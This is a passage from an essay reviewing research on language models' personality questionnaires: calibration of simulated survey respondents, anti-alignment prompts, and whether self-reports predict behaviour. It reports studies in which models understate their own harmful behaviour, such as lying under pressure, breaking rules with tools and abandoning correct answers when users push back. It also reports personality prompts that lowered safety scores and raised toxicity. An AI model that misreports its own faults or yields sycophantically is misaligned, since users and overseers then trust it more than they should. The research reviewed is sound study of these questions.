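At α = 0.5, the three divisions give 0.20/√0.10 = 0.632, 0.30/√0.25 = 0.600 and 0.50/√0.65 = 0.620. Dividing each by their sum, 1.853, gives the probabilities in the table. The resulting average is almost exactly right. At α = 1 the correction overshoots, and the simulated person's kindness is as far below the real people's average as it was above it before the correction.

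The real results followed a similar pattern. As the researchers raised α for Qwen3-32B, the bias fell in all six categories. With α near 0.5, all six were close to the human baseline, and at 1 several were below it. For GPT-4.1 mini, an α of 0.5 brought the average bias close to zero in all four source surveys.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's bias score fell on every question at every strength, so the researchers count no question as moving the wrong way. But a lower score is an improvement only where the model's answers started out more prosocial than people's. In the study's main results, this model's answers were already slightly less prosocial than people's, so a further fall would increase the error.

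### What the correction assumes

Calibration treats the model's neutral answer as bias, but that answer also contains information about how people usually respond. If nearly everyone says that friends are important, a good model will predict that answer with or without a persona. When the profile is irrelevant to the question, the probabilities with and without it are the same, so at α = 1 the formula makes every option equally likely, whatever real people say. At α = 0.5, it partly flattens the probabilities.

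Some of the improvement could therefore come from flattening, which pulls any lopsided set of answers towards the middle. The study's temperature test is evidence that flattening is not the main cause, since higher temperatures also flatten the probabilities but changed GPT-4.1 mini's bias by no more than 0.01. A direct control would flatten the persona's answers by the same amount without using the neutral prompt.

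Choosing the right α requires human answers, because without them a researcher cannot tell whether 0.5 has removed the bias or overcorrected. The same setting worked for two models, which is encouraging, but both answered questions from the same four surveys.

Calibration also needs the probability of each answer, which some commercial services do not provide. Sampling the same question many times would give an estimate but would cost more. Where the probabilities are available, calibration can require few extra requests, because the neutral prompt contains no persona and one neutral answer per question can serve every character. For 600 characters answering 120 items, it would add 120 requests to the original 72,000.

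The formula could be applied to questions about personality as well as values. Bai and colleagues already gave DeepSeek V3 the personality questionnaire without a profile and found low neuroticism, the kind of default that calibration is meant to remove. But calibration could not remove positive bias that comes from the profiles, because the neutral prompt contains no profile.

### Does the spread of answers come back?

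Neither study shows that it does. The two benevolence measures track whether answers are too kind, not how much they vary. They can therefore miss differences like the one in the invented example, where the average is right at α = 0.5 but only about a third of the simulated people choose the middle answer, compared with 60 per cent of the real ones.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found such errors when ten models simulated an unpublished 2010 experiment on how many packets of instant noodles Koreans would buy under 12 promotions. A baseline that repeated the overall human distribution for every promotion was 0.64 packets away from the human distributions on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.47 away. Some models predicted average purchases well but still had a worse distribution than the baseline. Asking for reasoning made the distributions worse, so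 the reasoning that reduced benevolence bias may make answers less realistic elsewhere.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that simulated answers to workplace-psychology questionnaires covered too narrow a range and were too consistent with one another. It is still unknown whether personality inventories have the same problem. A useful test for benevolence would be to calibrate the antisocial characters and check whether they then score below the human average on harm aversion.

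Other corrections adjust the spread of the answers directly, but they need more human data. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) collects at least 500 pairs of model and human answers to the same prompts, then estimates the difference between their averages and the ratio of their variances. If the model's answers had a quarter of the human variance, for example, a researcher could double each answer's distance from the average. That widens the range but does not show which characters should have been extreme.

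*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) adjusts the simulated answers to each question so that their distribution matches the human one, while keeping their order. In the example above, it would leave the two lower answers alone and move three fifths of the "very important" answers down to "fairly important", which would give exactly the human shares of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The method guarantees this match, but it needs human answers to every question, and a researcher who already has those may not need the simulation. One version adjusts the answers of Democrats, independents and Republicans separately, since the total can be correct even when the groups are wrong.

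If only group totals are needed, it may be simpler not to simulate individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) asked models either for single answers or for the full distribution of a group's answers. In one set of results, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from real answers (0 is a perfect match) was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with estimated distributions. Claude Sonnet's estimates for the World Values Survey were less accurate, at 0.037. However, estimating a distribution produces no individual characters, so it cannot provide the population for a simulation in which characters interact.

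### Compared with anti-alignment prompting

The three remedies faced different tests, so the sizes of their effects are not comparable.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-alignment prompt | one added instruction | total distance from human age curves fell by about 10 per cent in DeepSeek V3 | makes all answers less attractive, including accurate ones |
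| Matched forced choice | matched statements and a statistical scoring model | smaller fake-good shifts in all nine models | hides a lean that affects every trait |
| Contrastive calibration | neutral answers, answer probabilities and some human data | all six kinds of bias near the human baseline in Qwen3-32B at α = 0.5 | overshoots, or removes common answers along with the bias |

Matched forced choice suits a researcher who wants to know which traits stand out in a model or a character, and who expects the model to favor socially desirable answers. It is less suitable for simulated populations, where the overall level of traits such as kindness or anxiety also matters. Calibration keeps more of that level and has stronger results against human data, so it is the better candidate for simulated populations if some real answers are available to set α. The anti-alignment prompt is the only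 one of the three that works with any chat service and an unchanged questionnaire, but it has the weakest evidence.

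## Does a less flattering score describe behaviour any better?

A less flattering score probably doesn't describe behaviour much better when a chat model answers as itself. Big Five scores predict very little of what models do, and lowering them does not change that. Scores from simulated survey respondents don't have to predict behaviour, because the answers only need to match those of real people. Nobody appears to have tested whether anti-alignment prompts make scores match behaviour more closely, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

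### Matching people or predicting actions

Whether corrected scores are better depends on what they are used for. In a simulated population, they are better if their distribution is closer to that of the real population, which is how Bai and colleagues judged their prompt. As a description of the model itself, they are better only if they are a better guide to what the model does. The human average is the wrong target in this case, since an assistant may really be more patient than most people.

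Even then, a score can become more accurate on average without ranking cases any better. Suppose a model gives up correct answers under pressure on 10 per cent of history questions, 20 per cent of law questions and 30 per cent of physics questions, but predicts 20, 0 and 10 per cent. Its predictions are 10 points too low on average. They also put the subjects in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.5 between prediction and behaviour. An instruction that made every prediction 10 points less flattering would correct the average exactly but leave the correlation at −0.5. An anti-alignment prompt that shifts all answers by about the same amount can at best correct the average, not the order.

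### What trait scores predict

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some brought rewards and others penalties. For social bias, it matched names typical of different groups with good or bad words. For honesty, it answered factual questions, half of which contained made-up names, and gave its confidence in each answer, then gave it again after another look. The researchers compared its initial confidence with the accuracy of its answers and with its later confidence. For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer.

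Studies of people suggest which way each trait should affect each task; extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That share was highest for agreeableness, at 62 per cent, and lowest for neuroticism, at 45. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82 per cent.

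Han and colleagues also changed the self-reports by telling the models to be agreeable or self-regulated. The questionnaire made the agreeable persona easy to detect: with the other traits held equal, a run that scored one standard deviation higher on agreeableness had at least 36 times the odds of having the persona. A one standard deviation increase in sycophancy multiplied those odds by only 0.95 to 1.4, depending on how the persona was written. The self-regulated persona had no reliable effect on risk-taking. A large change in self-report can therefore leave related behaviour almost unchanged, which is a bad sign for a prompt that changes scores much less.

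The test was hard to pass, though. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. Each model's scores also varied only with the system prompt, temperature and random seed, so there was little real variation to predict.

### Questions closer to the behaviour

Most of the same researchers addressed the first problem in a follow-up with 11 models, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They compared the Big Five with questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. They asked these questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The table shows the correlations between self-report and behaviour.

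| | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, specific questions | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy, specific questions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking, specific questions | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias, specific questions | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| Best Big Five trait on any task | at most 0.07 | at most 0.07 |

Specific questions predicted behaviour clearly better than the Big Five did, but partly because the models could still see their answers. A model that had just answered questions about resisting pressure tended to act on those answers. When the questions and the behaviour test were in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear link between answers and behaviour. The link for Qwen3 235B, the best performer in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

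Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid social bias went on to make more stereotyped associations, so a flattering answer can be misleading. Less flattering answers would have been more accurate here only if they had come from the runs with the most bias. An instruction that lowers every answer would not single out those runs.

Self-reports also matched behaviour poorly on a questionnaire designed for language models. Contreras compared 25 models' self-reports with ratings of their replies to ordinary requests. The self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with ratings by 151 people, whereas the people's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with AI judges' ratings. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-report was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated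 it slightly more guarded than average. Only wordiness had a moderate correlation, 0.40, and even that was uncertain with 25 models.

There is a similar gap between the rules models endorse and the advice they give. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rewrote questionnaire statements as general rules for advising people, and built more than 2,000 realistic dilemmas from them. The 25 models they tested often endorsed thinking before acting, but then recommended the impulsive option. The rules and the dilemmas covered the same behaviour, so a mismatch between broad traits and narrow tasks cannot explain the gap. But the dilemmas were meant to be difficult, and a generally cautious adviser could reasonably recommend quick action in some of them.

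### When the answer becomes less flattering

The closest thing to a test of less flattering answers is an experiment that asked models about either themselves or AI agents in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often 12 models showed behaviours such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure or breaking rules while using tools. They then described each situation and asked the model how often it would act that way, or how often "capable AI agents in general" would.

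When asked about themselves, models understated their harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points on one of the nine tests. When asked about AI agents in general, they reported 15 points more harmful behaviour, which removed most of the understatement. Those answers also predicted the models' own behaviour somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.16 instead of 0.04.

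So a less flattering answer can be a better one, probably because flattering answers can all sit at the end of the scale. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 per cent for every school and university subject, which gives no information about which subjects are riskier. Similarly, a model might give the lowest rating to every statement about worry on a personality questionnaire. An anti-alignment prompt that moved its ratings away from the end of the scale could reveal differences that the flattering answers hid. If the answers already varied, the same prompt would mostly just make them less flattering.

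The models' predictions about themselves reflected general knowledge about AI assistants. When Blandfort and Pawar showed them the exact test questions, predictions about themselves reached a correlation of 0.24, and predictions about AI agents in general reached 0.28. The average of what other models said about themselves reached 0.35, though averaging also removes noise. The average of what other models actually did reached 0.53, without asking the model anything. The experiment tested specific misbehaviour rather than Big Five traits, but it gives no reason to expect models to show self-knowledge once the flattery is removed.

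Models can still describe themselves flatteringly when asked how they usually behave. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits. They asked the models to describe how they usually behave in conversation, not an ideal or what their policies require. Most of the closed models still described heroic, angelic characters. GPT-5's closest matches in fiction included Data, the scrupulous android in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the all-knowing helper in *The Good Place*. The study had no version of the prompt without the instruction to describe usual behaviour, so it can't show whether that instruction made the answers less flattering.

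An unflattering answer may also describe behaviour poorly. In the same study, the most prominent traits of Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, included "lewd", "genocidal" and "traitorous", which is hardly a more believable description of an assistant's everyday replies than GPT-5's angelic one.

To test anti-alignment prompting properly, researchers would have to collect scores with and without the prompt and compare both sets with what the models do.

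### Realistic scores, unrealistic characters

Simulated populations can match real people's personality scores and still behave differently. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied 248 conversations in which pairs of people played the buyer and seller of a sports jersey bought online, arguing over a refund, negative reviews and an apology. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash act out the same dispute. They drew the characters' Big Five profiles from the distribution of real people's scores, so positive bias in the assigned profiles was not an issue.

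The traits still affected people and models differently. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, and none of the three models reproduced this. More agreeable characters got worse deals in all three models, while no trait clearly predicted how well people did. Some effects did match. For example, extraverted people made more threats and appeals to their rights, and so did extraverted characters played by GPT-4o mini and Gemini. Whatever their traits, the models moved quickly to proposals and concessions, while people relied most on stating facts.

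The comparison probably exaggerates some of the differences. It mostly lists which effects were statistically significant in each group, and an effect of the same true size can be significant in 500 simulated disputes but not in 248 human ones. The human result for neuroticism was also only just significant, but it matters because neuroticism is the trait that anti-alignment prompting is supposed to make more realistic. If a model does not reproduce how anxiety affects a negotiation, giving its characters a realistic level of anxiety will not make them negotiate like people.

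Earlier simulations had found personality effects opposite to those seen in people. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) had language models play characters in two classic experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. More open people are more willing to accept unfair offers, but more open characters rejected more of them. In Milgram's obedience experiment, participants are ordered to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. More agreeable people give stronger shocks, probably because they find it hard to refuse, but more agreeable characters stopped earlier. GPT-4o's most agreeable characters all withdrew before the point where the victim pounds on the wall. The models seem to have taken "agreeable" to mean morally good, which would be a reasonable reading of the everyday word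 but not what the trait means.

### What happens when a prompt asks for worse traits

The agreeable characters' early withdrawal also shows that personality prompts can change what models do, despite the null results for sycophancy and risk-taking. The prompts in these experiments are usually stronger than an anti-alignment prompt, and some of their effects are harmful.

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, told models to answer benchmark questions as someone "extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and "extremely careless", among other things. Scores on safety benchmarks fell by 20 to 40 percentage points in GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and general knowledge scores also fell. A model told to be careless may be following the instruction when it gives wrong answers. One of the benchmarks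 measures knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks, so a lower score on it arguably indicates a safer model.

Another of their prompts combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. Bai and colleagues' prompt moved DeepSeek's characters in the same three directions, though only slightly. The extreme version lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by 26 points in GPT-4.1 and 22 points in Llama 3 70B, but lowered general knowledge scores by less than 3 points. This small drop is odd, because low conscientiousness alone had lowered general knowledge scores substantially. The size of these effects may depend heavily on the exact prompt.

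A prompt that asked for a middling level of every trait did not cause this damage. It moved self-reports towards 3 on the five-point scale, and safety scores changed little, mostly for the better. GPT-4.1's score for truthful answers rose by 3.9 points. This is the most reassuring result for anti-alignment prompting, which also makes answers less flattering but uses a different instruction.

Toxicity depends heavily on the trait. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, had three language models continue texts chosen to provoke offensive language. They used HEXACO, a six-trait personality model related to the Big Five. Its emotionality trait includes anxiety but also sentimentality, so it only partly matches neuroticism. The table shows average toxicity, estimated by an automatic classifier on a scale from 0 to 100.

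| Personality in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
| Low agreeableness | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| Low conscientiousness | 15.1 | 15.7 | 23.4 |
| High emotionality | 9.6 | 13.2 | 14.7 |
| High agreeableness | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

Prompts for low agreeableness made all three models more toxic and, in a separate test, made them choose more stereotyped answers. Anxious characters were less toxic than the unprompted models, and careless ones were less toxic in two of the three. Most of the other personality prompts lowered toxicity too, so part of the reduction may come from having any character description.

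An undesirable trait can even make a model sound nicer. On more ordinary texts, characters low in honesty-humility, HEXACO's trait for sincerity and modesty, wrote far more positively. The share of clearly positive replies from GPT-4o mini rose from 35 to 92 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that the characters were giving people exaggerated compliments, which a researcher who looked only at tone would have taken for an improvement.

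### Does the instruction stay in the questionnaire?

An anti-alignment prompt carries much less risk if it appears only in the questionnaire, because it cannot affect what the model does elsewhere once the researcher closes the conversation. It is also very different from telling a model to be extremely irresponsible.

The risk returns if the conversation continues. Kocielnik and colleagues found that leaving answers in the context changed how sycophantic models were afterwards. A character that has just rated itself as unkind might then behave less kindly, even if the instruction has been removed. The effect can also spread if a model uses the scores to write a fuller profile, as GLM-4 did in Bai and colleagues' earlier study. Moving the instruction into the system prompt of a whole simulation would apply it to every action the characters take. Nobody has measured the size of these effects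 with an anti-alignment prompt.

Keeping the instruction separate also has a drawback. If simulated people answer a questionnaire under the prompt and then negotiate or vote without it, their scores become more realistic but their actions still come from the original profiles. The researcher may then trust the simulation more, even though it has not changed.

### Is self-description worth measuring anyway?

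The sceptical view is that personality questionnaires reveal little beyond how a model talks about itself. The evidence for this is strong for the Big Five. The scores predict almost no behaviour, personas can change them without changing related actions, and even questions written for language models do only slightly better on most traits. On this view, a less flattering score shows only that the model describes itself differently, and researchers who want to know how it behaves should observe its behaviour directly.

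But some users, such as a company simulating a customer survey, need only the model's answers, and it makes no difference to them whether the simulated customers would act on those answers. Positive bias is then a real error, and an instruction that reduces it is useful even if we learn nothing about the model from it. Contreras likewise recommends the new questionnaire for studying how training shapes self-description, not for predicting behaviour.

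Users also get self-descriptions like these when they ask a chatbot whether it makes things up or gives in under pressure. An answer that understates the problem by 19 points could lead them to trust it too much. A less flattering answer would therefore help, even if it came from general knowledge about AI systems, but only if it were less flattering about the faults that affect users. A chatbot given a general instruction not to seem perfect might admit to being impatient, which does the user no harm, and still deny that it ever abandons a correct answer.
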